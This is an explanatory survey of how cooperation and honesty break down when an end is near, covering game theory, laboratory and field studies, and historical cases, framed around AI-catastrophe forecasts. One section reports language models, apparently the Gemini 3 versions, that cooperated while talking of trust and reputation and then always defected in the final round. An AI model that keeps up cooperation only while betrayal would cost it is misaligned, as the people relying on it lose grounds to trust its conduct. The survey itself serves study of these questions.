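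In their worked example, a rival gains as much from a shared market as it loses in a price war, and the rivals begin with a 10 percent suspicion. A rival stays out if the suspicion is greater than one half raised to the power of the number of towns left. That threshold is 6.25 percent with four towns left, so the rival stays out, but it rises to 12.5 percent with three left, so the rival enters. In Selten's 20 towns, the first 17 rivals would stay out, although the store would very probably lose by fighting any of them. A suspicion of 1 percent would still keep out the first 14.

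Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts together applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. They assumed a small chance that one player follows tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

Suppose the official in the ten-round game thinks that the researcher either plays tit for tat or always defects. The official could cooperate until the researcher defects and defect from then on, switching to defection in round 10 regardless. This would earn 32 points against tit for tat and 9 against a constant defector. Defecting from the start would earn 14 and 10 respectively. Cooperating first therefore risks 1 point for a chance to gain 18, so it is the better of the two plans if the chance that the researcher plays tit for tat is more than 1 in 19. In a hundred-round game, the threshold would be 1 in 199.

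A selfish researcher who understands this has a reason to imitate tit for tat. Defecting immediately would earn 5 points and then 1 in each of the nine later rounds, for a total of 14. Cooperating for eight rounds and betraying a still trusting official in round 9 would bring the total to 30.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a 10 percent chance of tit for tat, their formula rules out defection while more than 63 rounds remain, provided the players avoid equilibria that leave both worse off than necessary. In a game of a thousand rounds, they would cooperate for at least the first 937. The formula can overestimate defection. If one player is certain to follow tit for tat, it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although a sensible partner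 would defect only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

Cooperation can survive even if both players know that neither is committed to tit for tat. Suppose the official knows that the researcher is selfish, but the researcher is unsure whether the official knows. The researcher then imitates tit for tat, hoping to deceive the official. The official sees through this but pretends to be deceived to keep a profitable arrangement going. Kreps and colleagues show that further layers of uncertainty have the same effect. Cooperation depends on the researcher's selfishness never becoming common knowledge.

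Only some kinds of doubt make cooperation possible, however. If the official might enjoy mutual cooperation, but everyone knows that the researcher is selfish, both still defect in every round. The researcher will certainly defect in the last round, so the official will have no mutual cooperation to enjoy and will defect too, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so.

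Selfish people can therefore have a reason to act honestly for a long time, as long as others think they might be honest on principle. This also limits what a good record can prove. An official who has watched the researcher cooperate for years may have been watching an honest person or a selfish one who has not yet had reason to defect.

### Rewards and punishments in the last round

Cooperation unravels in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the last round can end only in mutual defection, so the players have nothing to offer or threaten at that point. Other games have a better and a worse equilibrium, and players can choose which one to end with based on how they behaved earlier.

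Suppose the researcher and the official can also start a public dispute at any meeting. If both do so, each loses 2 points. If only one does, that player loses 2 and the other, who has prepared no defence, loses 3. A player who backs out alone would therefore lose 3 instead of 2, so a dispute started by both is a second equilibrium alongside mutual defection.

The two players can now cooperate for nine rounds of a ten-round game. They agree to both defect in round 10, for 1 point each, if neither has betrayed the other by then, and to end with a dispute otherwise. A player who betrays in round 9 gains 2 points but loses 3 in round 10, so neither wants to do it. Each ends up with 28 points, compared with 10 in the ordinary game, even though both know exactly when the game will end.

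Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that if a game with a known end is long enough, players can come as close as they like to any of the average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in a game with no known end. Their theorem requires every player to have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-shot game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that it can be enough for one player to have two, if the others can use them to make that player help reward or punish a second player, and so on through the group.

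In practice, the threat is weakened because, once a betrayal has happened, both players would be better off if they agreed to forget it and avoid the dispute. A potential betrayer who expects such a reconciliation has little to fear. A victim angry enough to refuse makes the threat more convincing.

In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna argue that it matters more whether a game's final stage contains a large enough threat than whether the game is finite or infinite. A large threat could remain if AI only made a profession obsolete, but none would remain if humans went extinct.

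### When each player knows a different end date

Slight uncertainty about the end date can also prevent unravelling. *Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Neyman, 1999) showed that cooperation is possible in a long prisoner's dilemma even if the players very probably know the exact number of rounds and are never far wrong about it. Each may also know that the other knows, and know that the other knows this, and so on for a great many steps, as long as this chain eventually ends.

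*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) considers two colleagues who each know when they will leave but not when the other will. In every period, each can work or shirk. Working lowers a colleague's own payoff but raises the other's by more. The partnership ends when either leaves.

Someone who will leave after the next period still has a reason to work now. Their colleague probably has a later leaving date, and so will keep working next period if nobody has shirked so far. By working now, the person who is leaving can benefit from the colleague's work one last time, and they shirk only in their final period. If each person's work benefits the other twice as much as it burdens the worker, this arrangement is stable as long as there is at least a 50 percent chance each period that neither of them leaves.

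The arrangement is less secure if the two are likely to leave together, for example because their employer is failing. Each then suspects that the other is also about to shirk. With the same payoffs, the simple strategy fails once the chance of a shared leaving date reaches one third. Salmi proves that more complicated strategies, in which the players start shirking at random as their dates approach, can still preserve most cooperation if the dates are usually far off. Cooperation collapses completely only if the dates become public. Salmi suggests that organisations facing upheaval may do better to tell their staff privately.

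People who expect a catastrophe from AI would find that advice hard to follow, because many of them publish their forecasts so that others will act on them. Someone who hides a forecast from partners to keep their trust is also already being less than candid with them.

### Ann and Ben

Partners can also disagree about how long they have left. In an example invented for this reference, Ann and Ben deal with each other once a year, with the usual payoffs and a threshold of 0.5. Ann thinks they have a 40 percent chance of surviving each year, while Ben thinks the chance is 95 percent. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes their mind.

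If Ann cares only about her own points, she expects to gain 2 by betraying Ben now and to lose only 1.3 later. Ben estimates that he would lose 38 points by betraying Ann, so he would be willing to cooperate with a reliable partner for decades. But he can see that Ann has a reason to betray him. If he expects her to defect, he does better to defect as well, and they never cooperate, even though only Ann thinks the future is short.

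This result holds as long as Ben believes that Ann is selfish and that she holds the forecast, even if he is mistaken about both and the forecast is incorrect. An honest person who announces short timelines may therefore lose trust without doing anything wrong. This is an inference from the model, and real listeners may react differently. Some will take a frank warning as a sign of sincerity, and with some reason, because a person who planned to exploit Ben would do better to keep quiet about the forecast and let him go on cooperating.

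Ben also needs less reassurance than the example first suggests. At the 5 percent hazard he expects, a 3 percent chance that Ann will cooperate for as long as he does is enough, as before, because he would lose only 1 point if she betrayed him in the first year. But if he has to trust her with something valuable, such as confidential safety data, and a betrayal would leave him with minus 20 points instead of 0, that chance must be at least 37 percent. If Ann announces short timelines, she is therefore most likely to lose the trust that people would not give her just to see whether she cooperates.

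Ann could begin by explaining what she expects to end, because her reputation might outlast it. If she expects one dangerous year followed by many safer ones in which her reputation still counts, she has as much reason to stay honest as the partners described earlier, who stood to lose 16 points, and she should say so.

A promise to be honest would not help her much, since a selfish person would make the same promise. Her conduct since she adopted the forecast would be better evidence. A selfish person with Ann's beliefs would betray Ben immediately, which is worth 5.7 points, rather than cooperate for a year to build trust and then betray him, which is worth only 5.3. So if Ann has passed up a chance to gain by deceiving someone while believing that the end was near, Ben can conclude that something other than her future reputation keeps her honest. He could conclude less from the same act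 if she had expected a long career, because a selfish person might then have done it too. Ben would still have to judge whether the temptation she resisted was as large as the one she faces now.

Ann could also arrange to meet Ben every month instead of once a year. By her own forecast, each next meeting would then have a 93 percent chance of taking place, so even a selfish person in her position would want to keep Ben's trust. For a one-time decision, she could put down a deposit that she would lose if she broke her word, so that Ben would not have to rely on her view of the future.

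## Experiments on cooperation near the end of a game

Economists have tested these ideas by having people play the prisoner's dilemma for money, paid in proportion to the points they score. Players usually do not know who their partner is. The experimenter controls how long each game lasts and what the players know about its end.

### Random and fixed endings of equal expected length

People might cooperate more in longer games just because there are more rounds, even if the threat of later punishment has no effect on them. To test this, Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared games with random and fixed endings that had the same expected length. The players were 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other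 sessions, players knew the number of rounds in advance. Dal Bó compared games with a continuation probability of 3/4, which have an expected length of four rounds, with games of exactly four rounds, and games with a continuation probability of 1/2 with games of exactly two. One-shot games served as a baseline.

No two students met in more than one game. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games of each kind, when many students were still learning.

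| Type of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, 3/4 chance of another round | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Random ending, 1/2 chance of another round | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |
| One-shot game | 9–10 | | | |

The players in the top two rows expected the same number of rounds when they made their first choice, but those who knew which round would be last were already less cooperative. By round 4, they cooperated about as rarely as people in a one-shot game. Players also seem to foresee this decline in one another. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do, and found that these expectations were generally accurate and differed between games with fixed and random endings.

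Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, which allows a test of the threshold formula. Under the formula, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.54 for one set and 0.45 for the other. When the probability was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second. Crossing the threshold therefore made a large difference, but even above it, at least one player defected in about four-fifths of rounds.

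The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette shows that the chance of another round affects cooperation more as people gain practice. They pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 experiments with random endings or one-shot games, and estimated how often players with moderate payoffs would cooperate in the first round of a game. In people's first game, the estimate is 49 percent when the chance of another round is about 10 percent, and 62 percent when it is about 90 percent. By their fifteenth game, the estimates are 20 and 81 percent.

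Beginners respond only weakly to how long a game is likely to last. People face a catastrophe at most once, so they will be beginners at it, and their behaviour may change less than the results from practised players suggest. But someone who has read the last-period argument may behave like a practised player the first time.

### How defection spreads from the last round

People in experiments usually begin by cooperating, although backward induction implies defecting from the start. They learn to defect near the end, then a little earlier, and so on.

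*End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986) reports an experiment on 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld, who each played 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices by intercom and wrote down their reasons. They believed they would never meet the same opponent twice, but each played only within a group of six. Mutual cooperation paid each student 60 pfennigs a round, and betraying a cooperator paid 145.

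The students first had to learn to cooperate, and only later discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. In 96 percent of the last five games, both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and neither cooperated again once either had defected.

The average round in which students planned to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a simple model of learning. A student whose partner defects first will often plan to defect one round earlier in the next game, while one who defects first may wait a round longer, because the partner might have gone on cooperating. The first reaction was stronger, so students planned to defect earlier as they played more games.

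At the observed pace, cooperation would have disappeared after another 40 or so games. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether the decline would continue or level off. The groups also differed widely. By the last game, the students in one group planned to defect between rounds 5 and 6 on average, while those in another waited until round 9. Three students decided never to defect first.

Later experiments seemed to conflict, since some found that cooperation grew with practice. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed the data from five of them and ran a larger experiment at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, which were either all four rounds long or all eight. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 51 points, and mutual defection 39. In the "difficult" version, betraying a cooperator earned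 87 points and left the victim with 5. In the "easy" version, it earned 63 and left the victim with 22.

The second column of the next table gives the minimum probability that the partner follows the grim trigger for cooperation to be worth trying. At that probability, a player does equally well by following the grim trigger or by always defecting. In the other columns, the first figure is the percentage of students who cooperated in games 1 to 15, and the second is the percentage in games 16 to 30.

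| Version | Trust needed | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29 → 20 | 4 → 3 |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49 → 57 | 8 → 4 |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49 → 45 | 10 → 4 |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80 → 88 | 9 → 3 |

The two middle versions require the same trust, and students cooperated at similar rates at the start of both, although one game was twice as long. This result suggests that people cooperate in long games mainly because a longer game offers more to gain from cooperation. Many researchers had assumed that people do so because they cannot reason backwards through so many rounds.

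Embrey and colleagues traced the conflicting results to two kinds of learning that happen at the same time. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopt a threshold strategy, cooperating with a cooperative partner up to a chosen round and defecting from then on, which raises cooperation in the early rounds. They also gradually start defecting earlier, which lowers cooperation in the later rounds. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, for example, first-round cooperation rose from 36 to 86 percent over the experiment, while last-round cooperation fell from 14 percent to zero.

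The second kind of learning can be very slow. In the easy eight-round games, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier every ten games. Embrey and colleagues used their data to simulate what would happen if the students kept playing. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the easy eight-round version, more than 80 percent of players still cooperated in the first round after a thousand games, although the rate was falling.

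Cooperation also lasts better when players can respond to a betrayal at once. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea, who concluded that backward induction loses its force when players can react quickly.

### A month of daily games

Few people will stay in a laboratory long enough for researchers to see whether cooperation eventually disappears, so Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* online over 20 consecutive weekdays. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 94 completed the experiment. Each day, participants played up to 20 ten-round games with randomly chosen, anonymous partners.

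Over the first week, the players began defecting earlier in the game, as Selten and Stoecker's students had. After the seventh day, the timing of the first defection no longer changed significantly from day to day. Mao and colleagues found that 36 of the 94 players still cooperated in nearly every game until their partner defected. From the second day on, this group earned less than the other players. The others also cooperated for most of each game, and in an average game the first defection came around round 8. Over the experiment, players cooperated in more than 84 percent of rounds.

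Mao and colleagues argue that the loyal minority kept the majority from defecting even earlier, in line with the model of Kreps and colleagues. In Mao and colleagues' simulations, cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games when 40 percent of players were loyal, but unravelled completely when fewer than about 10 percent were.

When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative players from their own simulations, they found a smaller effect, with cooperation declining only somewhat faster. The payoffs may explain part of the difference. By the measure of trust in the table above, a player in the month-long experiment needed only an 11 percent chance of a reliable partner, less than in any of the New York games.

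More than 40 percent of players cooperated loyally at first, but some gave up after days of exploitation, so a shorter experiment would have overestimated the number of loyal players. One player complained of "being cheated over and over again in the final rounds" and began to defect progressively earlier, first in round 10, then in round 9, and finally in round 8.

The players also knew when the whole experiment would end. If the loyal ones had cooperated only to maintain general trust for their own later benefit, they should have cooperated less in the last few days. Mao and colleagues detected no such decline. But because partners were anonymous, no player had a personal reputation to protect, so the result is weak evidence about people who do.

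### Cooperation as a strategy and cooperation valued for itself

After the month-long experiment, the loyal players gave different reasons for their behaviour. Some cared about how their partners fared. Others wanted to be fair or felt guilty about defecting first. Some thought cooperation would benefit them over such a long experiment, and others gave no reason beyond the rule they followed.

These answers mix two kinds of cooperation, which can produce identical behavior until the last round. People who cooperate strategically do so to influence what their partner does later, and have no reason to continue once nothing later is at stake. People who cooperate intrinsically still have a reason to do so in the last round, because they value fairness, honesty or their partner's welfare for its own sake.

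Behavior in the last round is ambiguous evidence of why people cooperate. Embrey and colleagues point out that people who like to return kindness may defect in the last round because they expect their partner to. Someone who cooperates then may be acting out of habit or may have misunderstood the game. Two earlier experiments tried to separate the motives, one by telling players whether the current round was the last. According to Embrey and colleagues, both found that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons.

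This and the very low rates of last-round cooperation in New York suggest that experienced players who cooperate when playing strangers for money are mostly acting strategically, though the month-long experiment suggests that a sizeable minority are not.

### Language models in the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran the same test on 25 language models from seven developers. The study's analysis of endings covers 7,668 ten-round sequences of the prisoner's dilemma and related games. Before each choice, the model received the rules, the history of play and the total number of rounds.

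The models behaved in three broadly different ways:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and still in more than 54 percent of ninth rounds. In round 10 it never cooperated. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also never cooperated in the last round.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 56 and 57 percent of last rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 59 percent. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds, according to the earlier research that Affonso cites.
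- OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3 percent of cases in every round, so it had no cooperation to withdraw at the end.

Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as strategic cooperation of the kind Kreps and colleagues described. The written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models fits this interpretation, since they often mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, then switched to strategy and defection. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may instead value cooperation for its own sake. The Claude models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in the last round.

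The approaching end probably affected Claude Opus 4.6 even less than the 57 percent figure suggests. The model played only against simple computer programs, some of which defected regardless of what it did. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after a partner had cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after a partner had defected. Much of the decline in its cooperation between the first round and the last may therefore have been retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro also played only against these kinds of programs, but it defected in round 10 even against those that had always cooperated.

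Other explanations remain possible. Affonso notes that the Claude models may not tend to apply backward induction to such choices. In round 10, though, they only needed to compare the payoffs and notice that no rounds were left. The models may also have learned in training that cooperating is the approved answer in a familiar textbook game, and might behave differently when a real betrayal would bring a large gain. The estimates for individual models are imprecise because each model played only once against each program in each game.

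Results for one model also do not reliably predict results for the next. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation in the study fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A higher average cooperation rate can be misleading, since the newer Google models cooperated more overall but always defected at the end.

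In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studied cooperation in repeated games without a fixed end. Kang proved that, under certain conditions, agents that learn their partners' strategies from past play and weigh plans for the rest of the game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium can be cooperative, whereas agents that predict only the partner's next move and respond to it end up close to mutual defection. Simulations in which Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played against itself in five games agreed with the theory.

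Better planning can therefore make a model more cooperative while many rounds remain, but it would also help the model recognise when it has nothing more to gain from being trusted.

### From the laboratory to a catastrophe

The stakes in these experiments were small. In one of Dal Bó's games, a player whose partner defected could gain 12.5 cents by defecting too. Players in the month-long experiment earned about $4.47 a session. It is easy to be generous with so little at stake, and fewer people might resist a temptation large enough to make or ruin a career. In the eight-round New York games, first-round cooperation among experienced players fell from 88 to 57 percent when the payoffs made cooperation harder.

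But larger stakes also mean more harm to others. A player who defects in a laboratory costs a stranger a few cents, while a researcher who misleads a legislature may put many people at risk. Someone with intrinsic reasons for honesty therefore has more cause to be honest when the stakes are larger, so the 40 percent of loyal players in the month-long experiment could be too high or too low an estimate for people in the researcher's position.

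The last-period effect probably looks stronger in these experiments than it would among colleagues, because the players are strangers. Anonymous players cannot complain to a partner's employer or meet the partner again next week, so their choices in the last round have no consequences outside the game. Most people who work on AI safety deal with others who know their names and talk to one another. Their choices would stop having such consequences only if a catastrophe ended all those relationships at once.

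The results apply only partly to extinction because the games end harmlessly. Players survive to spend what they gained by defecting. The closest real parallel is an AI transition that leaves people alive and comfortable but makes their old reputations irrelevant. If everyone is about to die, money gained in the last round is worth almost nothing, and fear or grief may affect people in ways that no ten-round game can reproduce. The players also could not postpone the end, whereas the researcher is tempted to lie to prevent it. Economists study that problem with a different kind of game.

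Defecting in these games did not involve lying. The students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment chose between a high and a low price, and Dal Bó's participants chose between letters on a screen. None of them had promised to cooperate. People who choose a low price in round 10 might still refuse to give false testimony.

Dal Bó's comparison of random and fixed endings is the most useful of these results for people with short timelines, because forecasts about AI rarely name a certain date. A 3/4 chance of another round is close to what partners face if they deal once a year and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. In the fourth round of games with that 3/4 chance, 35 percent of players still cooperated, compared with 11 percent of those who knew the fourth round was the last. If people behave similarly outside the laboratory, a public countdown to a particular date would reduce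 cooperation more than a forecast with the same average wait but no fixed date.

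## Behaviour near real and virtual endings

In a prisoner's dilemma, the only way to react to an approaching end is to defect. Outside the laboratory, people can also give up saving, training and other efforts whose benefits would come too late, which is different from harming others by stealing, cheating or lying.

Suppose a training course takes effort worth 1 point now and brings half a point in every later year. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the trainee can expect four such years, so the course brings 2 points and is worth taking. If the chance is 50 percent, the trainee can expect only one such year, so the course brings half a point and isn't worth taking. Even a perfectly honest person would skip it. Whether someone would also start cheating depends on how much fear of later consequences had kept them honest. People's failure to invest near an end is therefore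 only weak evidence that they will betray each other.

### A game world before its deletion

In December 2011 the Korean company XLGames opened a test version of ArcheAge, an online fantasy game in which players can farm, build houses, trade, form guilds and fight. The test ran for about 11 weeks, after which the company deleted every character and its possessions. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) treats the deletion as a stand-in for the end of the world and analyses about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did.

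Fighting the other side was a normal part of the game, but killing a member of one's own side counted as murder and brought penalties that would no longer matter after the deletion. Murders made up a large share of kills at the start, probably because players were trying out the combat system and preying on newcomers. The share then fell, but began to rise again in roughly the last third of the test.

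Only 334 players, or 0.4 percent of everyone who took part, committed a murder in the last two weeks. Many people had stopped playing by then, but at least 3,150 regular players stayed until the end, so the share among those still active was at most about 11 percent. Some of the 334 had been killing their own side all along. Kang and colleagues sorted the 334 into four groups by their activities in the game, and murders rose sharply near the end in one of them.

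Much more commonly, players put less effort into strengthening their characters for later play. They completed far fewer quests and gained fewer levels. They also exchanged more messages and items, and formed more small groups to play together. The tone of their public chat did not become more negative, and in the guild channel it became steadily happier.

The share of their wealth that players spent each week levelled off after the fourth week and may have dipped slightly at the end. Kang and colleagues had expected players to spend their savings, since the money was about to disappear. But players need time to enjoy what they buy, so a purchase on the last day is worth little more than the unspent money.

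Because many players had quit before the test ended, Kang and colleagues could compare each player's last day with their own earlier days. They did this for the 22,945 players who had logged in on at least five days. They counted an activity as unusually high or low if it differed from the player's average by more than twice the normal day-to-day variation.

| On the player's last day | Players who stayed until the deletion | Players who quit earlier |
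|---|---|---|
| Activities most likely to rise | Messages, making and exchanging items, forming groups | Messages, deleting characters, making items, killing other players |
| Activities most likely to fall | Gaining levels, changing abilities, completing quests | Gaining levels, changing abilities, completing quests |
| Rank of player-killing among activities that rose | 48th | 6th |

The last-period argument does not predict the difference in killing, because neither group would be there the next day to face a penalty. Kang and colleagues suggest that the players who quit had lost their attachment to the game, while those who stayed still cared about it and kept to its norms. Some may instead have quit because they had spent an unpleasant evening killing and being killed. On either explanation, having no future in the game was not enough to make most players violent.

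The study is weak evidence about real catastrophes, because its setting may make people look either more or less treacherous than they are. Murdering a character on the last day did almost no harm, since the character was about to be deleted anyway, so players who would never seriously hurt anyone could kill for fun. But the players themselves survived. XLGames had already run three such tests and ran another before the game's release, so players could expect to meet their friends again in a new world. Betraying a guild would therefore have damaged a player's reputation, and the good behaviour of those who stayed may owe something to this as well as to conscience.

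### Sellers about to leave a market

On the auction site eBay, buyers rate sellers publicly, and a good record brings in more business. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed individual sellers over time. When a seller first received negative feedback, weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their average over their whole time there.

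This fits the last-period argument, since a seller who has decided to quit can take payment for goods and never send them. But buyers might also leave negative feedback about late parcels or unanswered questions because a seller who is losing interest may have stopped making an effort. Complaints could also cause the exit, if illness or a bad supplier leads to complaints that drive the seller out.

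Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage to sales. Sellers who have already lost a spotless record have less to protect, so they may take less care. This would resemble a last-period effect, except that the seller loses the good reputation while still in business. But whatever caused the first negative rating may also have caused the later ones.

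### Politicians who cannot stand again

Term limits make it easier to separate cause from effect, because the law sets the end date regardless of how the politician behaves. Brazilian mayors may serve no more than two terms in a row, so only those in their first term can seek re-election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011) compared the two groups' audit reports in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* and found that mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27 percent less money than those who could not.

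A mayor who steals public money has actively harmed others, so this result is some of the best field evidence for the last-period effect. *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) only partly confirmed it. The paper extended the analysis to audits from 2003 to 2015, using GPT-4 to extract the findings from 2,197 reports with about 185,000 pages. Auditors had found some corruption in 77 percent of cases. The rate was 4.7 percentage points lower for mayors who could stand again than for those who could not, but there was no clear difference in the number of corrupt acts or the share of money affected.

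The effect also varied over time. Dahis and colleagues confirmed it for 2003 and 2004, the years Ferraz and Finan had studied. It was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015.

Besides having different re-election prospects from first-term mayors, second-term mayors have won twice and have had more time to learn how to steal. To account for this, Dahis and colleagues compared places where the sitting mayor narrowly won re-election with places where the mayor narrowly lost to a newcomer. The estimated effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but too imprecise to contradict the main results.

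The risk of prosecution is one likely reason for the changes over time. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008, when the effect disappeared, were more likely to be prosecuted within five years than those elected in 2000. The risk then fell sharply for those elected in 2012, when the effect returned. Courts can punish a mayor who will never face the voters again, so when prosecution is likely, first-term and second-term mayors have similar reasons to behave. Four terms are too few to establish this. Dahis and colleagues also found some evidence for another explanation, that many new mayors from the growing Workers' Party temporarily made the first-term group more corrupt.

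A mayor's last term does not always end a political career, either. Of the second-term mayors elected in 2000, 12.7 percent ran for higher office after their term. A politician who no longer faces a town's voters may still have to answer to prosecutors, a party and the voters of a state.

American state legislators mostly respond to a final term by doing less work. In states with term limits, they miss about 12.7 percent of votes in their last permitted term, when they would otherwise miss about 10 percent, and they sponsor about 6 percent fewer bills. Their work declines more overall where the limit bars them for life than where they may return after sitting out a term. Their votes do not become systematically more liberal or conservative, although shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

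The public is not always worse off when politicians work less in their final term. Aidt and Shvets (2011) found that legislators in seven states brought less state money to their districts when they could not run again. This hurt their constituents but may have helped taxpayers elsewhere in the state, who would have shared the cost of the projects.

### Managers of failing banks

Banks are a harder case because their managers' conduct can cause them to fail. In the 1980s, large numbers of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, became insolvent, and the government had to repay the depositors. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) argued that some owners had deliberately bankrupted their firms for profit, rather than simply gambling and losing.

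Suppose a small savings bank, run honestly, would bring its owner $2 million over its lifetime. By overstating its profits, the owner can take out $5 million in dividends and salary before it collapses. If the government repays the depositors and the penalties for fraud are light, the owner makes $3 million more by looting the bank than by running it honestly. Unlike an owner who gambles on risky loans in the hope of saving the bank, one who loots it does not need it to survive.

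Looting resembles endgame reasoning because the owner gives up all future dealings for one large gain. But an owner can loot a firm that was not about to close. In repeated-game terms, betrayal is attractive because the temptation is enormous, rather than because another round is unlikely. The poorer the bank, the less an honest future is worth to its owner, so a smaller temptation is enough.

Misconduct was common at banks that failed. GAO's *Bank Insider Activities* (1994), a report by the investigative agency of the US Congress, covers 286 bank failures in 1990 and 1991. Investigators found fraud or other problems involving insiders at 61 percent of the banks, and named insider problems as a major cause of failure at 26 percent. Federal examiners had cited the banks for 561 insider violations in the three years before they failed. The agency also found violations at 13 banks that were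 still open and relatively healthy. Without knowing how common such violations are at healthy banks in general, we can't tell how much approaching failure increases misconduct.

The timing of fraud also fits poorly with a simple last-period effect. *Detection of Insider Abuse and Fraud Among U.S. Failed Banks*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites earlier research which found that internal fraud at banks increases during economic booms and comes to light in the recessions that follow. If managers stole mainly because they saw the end coming, fraud should increase as conditions worsen. Fraud may increase in booms because there is more money to steal and people are less suspicious. The banking evidence is therefore better evidence of the effects of weak supervision and large temptations than of short horizons.

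### The plague at Athens

Sellers, mayors and bankers all expect to go on living. The best-known account of people who did not is by the historian Thucydides, who caught the plague that struck Athens in 430 BC, early in its war with Sparta. He wrote in the second book of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the plague was the beginning of greater lawlessness in the city.

Thucydides describes, among other things, a loss of interest in the future. Athenians saw rich people die suddenly and others inherit their property at once. They decided to spend quickly and enjoy themselves, since their lives and their money seemed equally short-lived. Few were willing to work hard for an honourable goal, because they did not know whether they would live to reach it.

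He also describes crime, which he explains by the belief that nobody would have time to react, almost as in step 6 of the researcher's argument. Offenders did not expect to live long enough to be tried and punished. They felt that a much heavier sentence already hung over them, and that they might as well enjoy life a little before it fell. Fear of the gods did not restrain them either, since the pious and the impious were dying alike.

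But Thucydides also reports that people who cared about doing right were ashamed to think of their own safety and went into their friends' houses to look after them, and that many died as a result. Those who had recovered took the most pity on the sick and dying. They knew what the disease was like, and they were no longer afraid for themselves because a second infection was never fatal.

Thucydides gives no figures for crime, so we cannot tell from his account whether the lawless were a majority or a conspicuous few, like the 334 killers in ArcheAge. He placed the plague directly after a speech in which Pericles, the city's leading politician, praises the Athenians' respect for the law, and he may have sharpened the contrast for effect. Besides making people expect to die soon, the plague killed their relatives, left bodies lying in the streets and overwhelmed a city already crowded with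 refugees from the war. Any of these could have weakened ordinary restraints, even among people who expected to survive.

### Followers of a dated prophecy

Harold Camping, the president of the American Christian network Family Radio, announced that the saved would rise to heaven on May 21, 2011. Everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until October, when God would destroy what remained. The network spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) used the prophecy to test whether his followers really believed it.

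In the two weeks before May 21, researchers approached people leaving Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered each a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks. The later payment would come after May 21, when a believer would expect to have no use for it. Participants chose in private, and the researchers paid some of them according to their choices. For comparison, they offered the same choice to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who also expect a day of judgment but do not claim to know when it will come.

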